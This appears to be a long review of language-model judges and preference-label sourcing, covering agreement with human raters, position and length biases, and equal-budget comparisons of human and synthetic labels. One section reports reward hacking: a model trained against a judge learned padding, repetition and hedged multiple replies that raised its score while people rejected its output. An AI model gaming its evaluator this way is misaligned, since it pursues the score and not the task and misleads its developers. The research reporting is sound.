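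| Evaluator | GPT-4's ratings, Soda-Eval | Human ratings, FED | Human ratings, DSTC10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, before | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3-mini, after | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no training | not tested | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The large gains in the first column show that the small models learned to imitate GPT-4, but their agreement with people barely improved, and Llama-3's fell on FED. This may be partly because the older collections contain replies from weaker chatbots, with faults that are rare in Soda. The study has no large set of human ratings for Soda itself, so it is hard to tell how far the models learned to judge replies well rather than copy GPT-4's particular scoring habits.

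### How closely judges match people in conversation

Agreement between model judges and people varies widely with the question they are asked. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate whole conversations. The Spearman correlation between its ratings and human ratings was 0.683 on FED-Dial, a collection of 125 everyday conversations, but only 0.222 to 0.268 on three collections of task-oriented conversations that people had rated for user satisfaction.

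Speakers' own opinions of a conversation are also hard for judges to predict. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who had filled in surveys about them afterwards. The scores from the best of four judges had a correlation of 0.32 with the speakers' answers. The judges could usually tell a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one, and two were right in over 93% of cases, compared with 83% for always choosing the longer conversation.

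Züfle and colleagues also had people compare calls in which a customer booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. People agreed on which agent handled the task better in 84% of comparisons. Choosing the shorter call matched people's verdict in 65%, and no language model judge did better. All the judges were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

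Judges do much better when the answer is visible in the transcript. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers a word or two of help into a person's ear during a conversation. GPT-4o and 21 people rated whether each suggestion was relevant and whether the person being helped used it. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.652 with a person's, compared with 0.636 between two people.

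Results from the second half of 2026 are mostly strong for questions of this kind:

- In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.759 with people's average ratings of communication skills.
- In *MultiTalk* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B had correlations of at least 0.84 with people on 100 samples of spoken conversation among several speakers.
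- In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five experts in 89.3% of cases, on questions such as whether a speaker had kept to an assigned role. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 agreed in 85.0%.

The experts in the last study agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. A majority verdict is easier to match than a single opinion, so these figures do not prove that Opus 5 is better than an expert.

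Even a newer model can agree poorly with human raters. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 used a scale from 0 to 2 to rate a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. They also rated whether the answers were based on the documents the chatbot had found. Those averages were almost identical, and kappa was 0.40.

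More subjective qualities are even harder to judge. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human raters on 50 model-written replies, each replacing a real one. The correlation was above 0.5 for whether the reply matched the real one in meaning and for whether it matched in information. It was 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompts.

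Judges are more dependable for ranking whole systems, because averaging reduces noise. In *AnthroDial* (2026), two model judges and human annotators agreed on the two worst of six chat models, and all put the same model first or tied for first. The order of the models in between varied by rater.

With so much variation, a developer needs to check a judge's labels against human ones on the task at hand. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

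### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Position, length and style can all influence a judge regardless of quality. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because the developer controls the order. In the study by Züfle and colleagues, two of the judges chose the first conversation about 90% of the time. Judges also differ in which position they prefer. When they stuck to one position, the largest PaLM 2 model nearly always chose the first reply and the smallest nearly always chose the second. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect, whichever position the judge prefers.

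Swapping the order of the replies does not correct a judge's bias towards length or style, because these are properties of the replies themselves. Dubois and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research showing that judges recognise and favour their own writing, and later work that links this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could also favour text by other models that write similarly.

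Such biases matter more than their size suggests. Suppose a short, accurate answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a long, padded one deserves 6. People's ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points but no shared bias. The judge's random error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but it rates the long answer 2 points too high. On average, people rate the short answer 1 point higher than the long one, while the judge rates it 1 point lower.

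Suppose a fifth of all pairs are like this. In the rest, one answer is also better by 1 point, but both are the same length, so the judge has no bias. The table shows how often the better answer gets the higher average rating.

| Ratings per answer | People, all pairs | Judge, equal length | Judge, longer answer worse | Judge, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 99% | 1% | 80% |
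| 9 | 86% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 25 | 96% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

One verdict from the judge is more accurate than one person's rating, and three verdicts are more accurate than three people's combined ratings. But the judge cannot exceed 80% accuracy, because extra verdicts only make it more consistently wrong about the padded answers. The combined ratings of nine people are more accurate than the judge.

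An evaluator trained on the judge's labels would learn to reward length. Training on many similar examples has much the same effect as averaging, which reduces random errors but does not remove a consistent preference for longer responses.

Random labeling errors hurt training when data is limited. Dubois and colleagues created a pool of 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their labels to imitate human inconsistency. A chatbot trained on 10,000 response pairs with these labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than before training.

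Real crowd workers were inconsistent too. A worker's label differed from the majority of three others in about 35% of cases, compared with 10% for repeated labels from GPT-4. Yet human judges preferred the chatbot trained with the workers' labels. This would be expected if GPT-4's labels contained fewer random errors but differed consistently from people's preferences.

Using several different judges can remove some of the bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a study in which a varied panel of smaller models matched human judgments better than a single judge did, showed less bias towards its own writing, and cost less. A panel helps when its members are biased towards different styles, but averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as one towards long answers.

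### Training a chatbot against a judge

A chatbot trained to maximize a judge's score will exploit the judge's biases, a problem known as reward hacking. Gandhi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. Another copy of the model judged each prediction against the real reply, giving up to 1 point for matching the reply's meaning and up to 1 for including the same information.

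The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying. The researchers then showed two people the model's reply and the real one for 100 conversations, without saying which was which. Before training, the model's reply won 36.5% of the time. After training against the judge, the model won no comparisons, with or without reasoning.

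The trained models wrote long, overly polite replies that repeated details from the conversation and asked unnecessary questions. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, which improved the chance that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models began using other tricks. A model trained only to imitate the real replies, without a judge, won 47% of comparisons.

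The researchers had checked the judge beforehand, and its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude Opus 4.5's on both qualities. But they had checked it only on ordinary replies, and training produced very unusual ones. Deriu and colleagues found the same weakness in evaluators trained on random negatives.

A stronger judge offers some protection, since the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Gandhi and colleagues did not train against it because of its price and limits on the number of calls. Developers are therefore likely to use a cheap judge or a small trained evaluator during training, where its weaknesses do the most damage.

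### Shared biases in human labels

One defence of judge models is that people have shared biases too, such as a preference for confident or generic answers. In AlpacaFarm, crowd workers and judge models both preferred longer answers, so replacing the judges with people would not have removed that bias.

If the aim is a chatbot that people like, the evaluator should learn preferences that human raters share with its users, but not a judge's preference for its own phrasing. However, raters are not always typical of users, and a preference for answers that are confident but wrong is harmful even if everyone shares it.

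Human raters can also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated on the same four qualities. The scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

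Random error cannot explain the difference. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four workers' ratings. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's average no better than the judge's ratings did. Ratings from a judge 64 times the size of the smallest one tested still had almost no correlation with the crowd's.

The crowd workers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary was about, but hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written it. An evaluator trained on them would have learned little about which system writes better summaries, however many ratings the developer bought. The experts worked in two rounds and could see one another's first ratings during the second, so the gap between them and the crowd workers may be due to the procedure as well as to expertise.

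## What the same money buys from each source

A judge model's labels can be a better purchase than human labels even if they are individually worse, because the same money buys many more of them. In the study by Lee and colleagues, human labels trained more accurate reward models than the judge's labels did, but cost an estimated twelve times as much.

### Equal numbers and equal spending

Comparing equal numbers of human and automatic labels shows which kind is more informative, which matters to a developer who has only 5,000 conversations and wants the best labels for them. A developer with $1,000 and plenty of conversations needs a comparison at equal spending. The table uses prices from several projects between 2022 and 2026.

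| Label | Price | Labels for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference pair, as priced by Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | 769 |
| Crowd worker's comparison in AlpacaFarm | $0.30 | 3,300 |
| GPT-4's rating of a reply in Soda-Eval | $0.011 | 94,000 |
| Generated pair of answers with 32 votes from a judge model | $0.010 | 98,000 |
| Hard negative written by GPT-3 for Pneg | $0.006 | 167,000 |
| Random negative | Almost nothing | As many as the conversations allow |

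A simple model shows how the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that an evaluator trained on *n* labels has an accuracy, in percent, of

accuracy = ceiling − 100 / √*n*

Suppose an evaluator can score at most 80 when trained on human labels and at most 74 when trained on an automatic judge's labels, because the judge has biases that more labels do not remove. With equal numbers of labels, the evaluator trained on human labels always scores 6 points higher. The result is different with equal budgets if a human label costs $1.30 and a judge's label costs 1 cent, since the same money then buys 130 times as many judge labels.

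| Budget | Human labels | Accuracy | Judge labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 77 | 68.6% | 10,000 | 73.0% |
| $300 | 231 | 73.4% | 30,000 | 73.4% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 76.4% | 100,000 | 73.7% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 79.0% | 1,300,000 | 73.9% |

The judge's labels are the better purchase for budgets below about $300, and human labels are better for larger ones. Real learning curves may not have this shape, so only an experiment can show whether and where they cross.

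*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021) compared GPT-3 labels with human labels on several language tasks. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels trained a model as well as $27.50 worth of human labels. For summarization, $4.40 worth of GPT-3 labels matched $70.40 worth of human labels. With an ample budget, human labels gave the best results.

### A fixed budget for preference pairs

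Banerjee and colleagues conducted the most thorough equal-cost study of preference data. They borrowed their approach from *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which examined how to divide a fixed budget between example answers and preference pairs, and used it to study whether to spend the money on human or synthetic pairs.

They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. For the first task, their human comparisons came mainly from HelpSteer3. For summaries, they used TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons published by OpenAI.

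They made the synthetic pairs for helpfulness in four steps:

1. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 writes a user's opening message in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, then continues both sides of the conversation for up to three turns.
2. The same model writes two answers to the last message.
3. A program removes near-duplicates, stray commentary and texts of unusual length. Across both tasks, this discards about half of the material.
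4. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compares the two answers 32 times, and the majority decides which is better.

For the summarisation task, the first model wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries of it.

Each model in the experiment first learned to imitate the better answers, then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the trained model's answer.

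A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. The price of a human pair, $1.30, is an estimate from Anthropic's red-teaming project. $100 therefore bought 76 human pairs, 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 5,150 synthetic summary pairs. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus $13,000 for human data, which bought 10,000 pairs.

### What each budget bought

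At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues tested both sources, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Models trained on the human-labelled HelpSteer3 data stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

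Banerjee and colleagues write that human data needs a budget "roughly two orders of magnitude larger" to catch up. This is an upper estimate, because they tested no human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000, and for Llama and Qwen, human data could catch up anywhere in that range.

Anthropic's human preference data did worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from the same collection as Anthropic's data. SHP did worse still. The results therefore depended on which human dataset was used, as well as on whether the labels came from people or a model.

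On summarisation, synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first $100, and human data never matched its results. Olmo and Llama could barely summarise before training, and human pairs made little difference until the budget reached $13,000. At that budget, Llama's win rate with human data was 59%, compared with a peak of 72% with synthetic data.

Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and the first human pairs made it worse.

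| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer would have spent $7,800 to return Qwen to its original performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has, and that more data is needed to improve it. Even after training on 12,000 pairs, Qwen performed well below the level reached with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data.

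They attribute the early ceiling on results from synthetic data to its lack of variety, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it. As Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell at higher budgets, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The share for Llama's summaries rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as their win rate fell.

### Splitting the budget

Dividing the money between the sources did not combine their strengths. The large price difference makes such mixtures lopsided. If a share α of the budget goes to human data,

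human pairs / synthetic pairs = α / (1 − α) × (synthetic price / human price)

When 90% of the money goes to human helpfulness pairs, the other 10% still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for each human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested splits of a $13,000 budget that spent 95% to 99% on human data. At 99%, the budget buys 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% for every split, below the 59% from human data alone. Mixing did best with Qwen on helpfulness, where one of two training runs slightly beat human data alone, but the average of the two runs did not.

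One possible reason is that the models learned to imitate answers in two different styles. Their summaries averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training and 213 after human training. These experiments also chose the human pairs without considering where a person's judgement would help most. In *RLTHF* (2025), targeted human labels on only 6% to 7% of pairs gave better results than either source alone.

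### Most of the money went on repeated verdicts

The synthetic data could have been far cheaper. The helpfulness set cost $1,068.23, of which $1,052.67 went to judging and only $15.56 to writing all the conversations and answers. Judging was expensive because each of the 105,882 pairs received 32 verdicts, or about 3.4 million verdicts at 0.03 cents each. Nearly three-quarters of the judging cost went to the explanations that the judge wrote.

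With one verdict per pair, the cost would have been

($15.56 + $1,052.67 / 32) / 105,128 = $0.0005 per pair

where 105,128 is the number of pairs left after Banerjee and colleagues removed ties. That is about one twenty-second of the original price. The same change would cut the price of a summary pair from $0.0194 to $0.0007.

The loss in reliability would be modest. Since about 92% of the verdicts on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, a single verdict would give a different label about 8% of the time. For summaries, it would do so about 12% of the time. If these differences are random, they weaken the average signal by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of reversed labels. The number of labels needed to make up for them grows by

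1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

A developer would need about 1.4 times as many automatically labeled pairs as human-labeled ones for helpfulness and 1.7 times as many for summaries, but each would cost a small fraction of the price. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly reversed labels in several preference datasets and found that reward models were fairly robust to the errors.

Two verdicts per pair, one in each order to offset position bias, would cost about $0.0008.

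With these savings, synthetic pairs would produce the same results on smaller budgets, but their best results would not improve. The 39,000 helpfulness pairs that cost $400 would cost about $18 with one verdict per pair instead of 32. But the models had already stopped improving by that number of pairs, so spending the other $382 on more pairs from the same generator would probably achieve little.

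### The price of the human pairs

Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves with human prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the conclusions held, but that range is narrow. Liu and colleagues paid an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair their annotators checked. At those prices, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000. At $1,000, a budget within the main comparison, human data would beat synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models.

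Ten cents is implausibly low for HelpSteer3, whose samples average 1,052 tokens, or about 800 words. At $15 an hour, paying a rater just to read one would cost around 80 cents. TL;DR samples average 356 tokens, so reading one would cost about 27 cents. Pricing both at $1.30 therefore probably overstates the cost of human labels more for summary pairs than for helpfulness pairs.

In this summarisation experiment, human data stayed below the best result from synthetic data at every number of pairs tested. Even if people had supplied 10,000 comparisons for free, the synthetic pairs would have trained the better summariser, at least according to gpt-oss-20b.

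### A judge model scored the results

A model judge may be biased towards systems trained on another model judge's output, even though the two judges in this study came from different developers.

As a check, two of the study's authors made the same 50 comparisons per task as the scoring judge. The table gives raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
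|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. The two people also agreed so little about summaries that matching their agreement rate is a low standard for the judge.

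The agreement rate also does not show which models benefit from the disagreements. Suppose the judge and a person disagree on a quarter of comparisons. If the disagreements split evenly, the judge and the person produce the same win rate. If two-thirds of them favour the trained model, the judge's win rate is 8 points too high. If a bias of that size applied only to models trained on synthetic data, it would account for more than half of the 13-point gap between Llama's best results on summaries. Having people compare the synthetic-trained and human-trained models directly would be a more useful check.

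One reason to doubt the summarisation results is that the synthetic pairs were labelled by a standard close to the one used in the test. The instructions for labelling the synthetic summaries and for scoring the final ones open with the same question and define coverage, accuracy and coherence in similar words. The human raters behind TL;DR worked from different instructions.

The scoring instructions also tell the judge to treat conciseness as a precondition, ahead of coverage or accuracy. This would favor the models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries were less than half as long on average. On helpfulness, any length bias probably favored the models trained on HelpSteer3, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Those models' answers averaged 288 tokens, compared with 82 for the models trained on synthetic pairs.

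The size of the models also limits how far the result applies. A stronger generator and judge might raise the best performance reached with synthetic data, or reach the same performance at a different price. Banerjee and colleagues tested neither possibility, and they trained only a small set of added parameters.

### From chat models to evaluators

The study trained chat models, so several of the effects it found are faults in writing, such as stopping mid-sentence or getting worse at summarising. These faults would not affect an evaluator, so human labels might become competitive at a smaller budget when used to train one.

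A reward model that agrees with people less often can still produce a chat model whose outputs people prefer. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from a short judge prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The short-prompt reward model agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs, and the detailed-prompt one on 74.2%. Yet people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the detailed-prompt reward model in 59% of comparisons.

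Some studies tested the reward models themselves on human labels. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write an answer, then a deliberately better or worse version of it by changing qualities such as completeness or accuracy. The table shows how often two small reward models, based on Google's Gemini Nano, agreed with people after training on human pairs or on pairs written by GPT-4.

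| Task | Reward model | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Nano-1 | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| Answering questions | Nano-2 | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Summaries | Nano-1 | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Summaries | Nano-2 | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Human pairs did better in all four cases, including summaries, for which Shen and colleagues drew their human pairs from the same OpenAI collection as Banerjee and colleagues. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their human training data had an advantage because it resembled the test data.

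The synthetic pairs cost $41 for questions and $149 for summaries. At $1.30 each, the 14,982 human pairs for questions would cost about $19,500, and the 92,534 for summaries about $120,000. The money spent on synthetic pairs would have bought only 31 human pairs for questions and 114 for summaries, which are unlikely to be enough to train a useful evaluator. So for these reward models, synthetic data is almost certainly better at the lower budget and human data is better at the higher one, as in the simple model. The study does not show at what budget human data becomes better.

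Two other studies give points along the way:

- *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) trained a reward model on human labels for 15% of Anthropic's preference pairs and had it label more pairs itself. Its accuracy was 68.56% at a cost of $0.10 per pair, compared with 70.45% at $0.67 for human labels throughout. The last 1.9 points therefore took 85% of the money.
- *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 human labels to label the rest of a dataset automatically. Chat models trained on the result did as well as those trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. At $1.30 each, that would save $650 to $2,600.

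More cheap data can also fail to improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their initial set, and performance hardly changed. With their selection and checking procedure, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### An equal-cost test against human judgement

The closest match to an equal-cost test of dialogue evaluators is a study of a different task, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Like dialogue evaluators, the classifiers learned from labels and had to match people's judgements on new text. The test set was 1,200 comments that several people had labelled, with some held back for tuning.

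The human labels cost about 8 cents each because the comments were short. GPT-5.2's labels cost about a tenth of a cent each. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over hostile and other comments, for classifiers based on four language models.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
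| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human ones, except ModernGBERT, which did better with GPT-5.2's. The larger GPT-5.2 set cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels and gave better results on three of the four classifiers. The fairest comparison of spending is with the 530 human labels for comments that a program picked because the classifier was least sure about them. GPT-5.2's labels cost less than these and did better on three classifiers by 0.048 to 0.068, with little difference on the fourth.

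This is stronger evidence for cheap labels than a win rate from another judge model, because people set the standard. But hostility in a short comment is easier to define than the quality of a reply. Hakimi and colleagues broke the task into two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 for one overall verdict instead, the classifiers trained on 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. The choice of model mattered too, since labels from Qwen3.5 only matched human ones overall, even at the larger scale.

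Classifiers trained on the cheaper labels also tended to make more of their errors with high confidence. Confidence was above 90% in 2% to 14% of the errors made by classifiers trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set. A developer who asked people to review only the uncertain cases would therefore miss a larger share of the errors with the GPT-5.2 labels.

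## Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Developers can combine human and automatic labels. DEB became much better at rejecting misleading replies when researchers added human-written hard negatives for just 100 conversations to the random negatives in its training data. Developers can also use human labels to guide a judge model, train a small model that labels the rest of the data, replace the automatic labels most likely to be wrong, or correct a judge model's scores.

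### Human labels as examples for a judge

Liu and colleagues used human labels to clean up 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They needed the pairs to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Every pair already had a label, but many labels were unreliable.

The first stage had eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on pairs that people have checked.
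2. Find the human-checked pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and search the unchecked pool for similar pairs.
3. Have several language models label the pairs found. Their prompts include similar pairs with human labels as examples, and their combined votes decide.
4. Have people check more pairs, which serve as tests and examples in the next round.

The number of similar pairs the search returns depends on *p*, the probability that the reward model gives to the reply people preferred. The search returns eight pairs if *p* is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up. For example, it adds four new pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when *p* is 0.95.

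The first stage produced about a million pairs, and the second covered tens of millions more without further human work. A pair stayed if its existing label agreed with the reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models relabelled it, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. As another filter, Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human-checked pairs alone. They kept pairs whose labels agreed with this model and with either the language models or the main reward model.

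About 26 million pairs remained. Skywork's annotators probably checked around 100,000, or one for every 260 pairs in the final set.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added the pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6, probably because many of the original labels were the wrong way round.

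The 290,000 pairs that were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model came from a preliminary run and made up 1.8% of its 16-million-pair mixture. The comparison used six benchmarks. The result is good evidence of the pairs' quality, but a developer could not have bought those pairs alone for 1.8% of the cost, because selecting them depended on the human labels and reward models from the earlier rounds.

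Liu and colleagues also measured what each part of the procedure contributed in a single round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with language model labelling without examples. The examples helped less than half as much as human filtering, but they cost almost nothing for each additional pair.

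The second stage can miss length bias. If both the original label and the reward model favour a long answer for its length, the pair stays in the data without anyone checking it. The filter trained on human labels offers some protection, and the results suggest the problem was not severe. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

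### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

A developer with only a few hundred human labels can train a very small model to imitate them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* uses a linear probe, which reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on each conversation with each of its two replies, for 500 human-labelled pairs. Record the activations at the last token, in layers just past the middle of the model.
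2. Train the probe to predict from these numbers whether people preferred the reply. With *h* for the activations, the probe computes σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are the only values it learns.
3. Score both replies in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and mark the one with the higher score as better.
4. Train a chat model on all these pairs.

Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The probe is a simple dialogue evaluator but not an accurate one, and it matched people's choices in 57% to 62% of pairs in Anthropic's preference data. Prompting the language models to judge the same pairs was no better than guessing, even with a 14-billion-parameter model.

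By the earlier estimate, when raters agree with one another 63% of the time, as they did on this data, a single rater picks the majority's choice in about 76% of pairs. A perfect predictor of that choice would therefore match about 76% of the labels, so the paper sets the limit too low by treating the 63% agreement rate as roughly the highest accuracy possible.

Even so, the probe's labels were useful because there were so many of them. The researchers compared chat models trained on the 50,000 probe labels with models trained directly on the 500 human labels. A judge model rated the probe version higher for four of the five language models they tried. For the largest, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, the probe version won 47% of comparisons, lost 29% and tied the rest.

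The researchers then gave direct training more human labels while keeping the probe at 500. The Qwen probe version won 47% and lost 41% against direct training on 1,000 labels, but won only 35% and lost 56% against direct training on 2,500. The paper reports that direct training overtakes the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for all five models, although for Gemma 3 it was already slightly ahead at 1,000.

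A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If a share *e* of labels is wrong at random, each label is worth (1 − 2*e*)² of a correct one. With 40% of the probe's labels wrong,

50,000 × (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 2,000

so the probe's labels should be worth about 2,000 human ones. At accuracies of 57% and 62%, the result is about 1,000 and 2,900. The close match with the experiment is partly luck, since a probe's errors are not random.

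The method may be most useful for groups whose preferences differ from those chat models learn in training. The researchers examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Before chat training, a small Llama model's activations differed clearly between the replies these people chose and those they rejected. Chat training mostly removed this difference. A chat model may therefore be a poor judge for such groups, but a probe on the original model could still learn from a few hundred of their labels.

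### Choosing what people label

The 500 pairs for the probe did not need to be specially chosen. But when an automatic procedure has already labelled every pair, a human label is useful only for the pairs it got wrong, so *RLTHF* looks for those.

A language model first labels the better reply in each pair, and a reward model learns from these labels. The program then sorts the pairs by the reward model's score for the reply labelled better minus its score for the other reply.

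A negative lead means the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on. This happens because the reward model learns the patterns most labels follow. If the language model chose the specific answer in hundreds of pairs but the vague one in a similar pair, the reward model will tend to score the specific answer higher in that pair too.

The program looks for sharp bends in the curve of sorted leads to estimate where the labels stop being reliable. Suppose they look reliable above a lead of 2. The program keeps those labels and reverses the ones with a lead below −2, on the assumption that such strong contradictions are mistakes. People label some of the remaining pairs, starting with those just above −2. The reward model then learns from the corrected labels, and the process repeats.

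With this method, a dataset with human labels for 6% to 7% of its pairs matched the quality of a fully human-labelled one. For 100,000 pairs, those human labels would cost $7,800 to $9,100 at $1.30 each, and a judge model at a cent per pair would add about $1,000. Human labels for every pair would cost $130,000.

The method can miss errors that follow a pattern. If the language model consistently favours padded answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will have large positive leads. Nobody will check them, apart from a small sample at the start, which covers less than 0.1% of the data and comes from the most confident labels, to make sure that the language model can broadly do the task.

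Other methods choose pairs by predicting the benefit of a human label. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and language model labels, then choose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a related system for labelling products in online shops, which decides which items a language model can label directly, which need longer reasoning and which should go to a person.

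### Evidence from hate speech

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) counted how often human labels corrected a language model's mistakes. Their task was detecting hate speech, not evaluating dialogue. They took a BERT classifier trained on one collection of posts and adapted it to another, for all six ordered pairs among three collections.

The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 labelled the new posts, and the classifier learned from LLaMA's high-confidence labels. The researchers then added human labels in batches of 200, replacing LLaMA's labels for the same posts. The table shows the classifier's average AUC when they chose the posts for human labelling at random. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

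| Human labels | Without LLaMA's labels | With LLaMA's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

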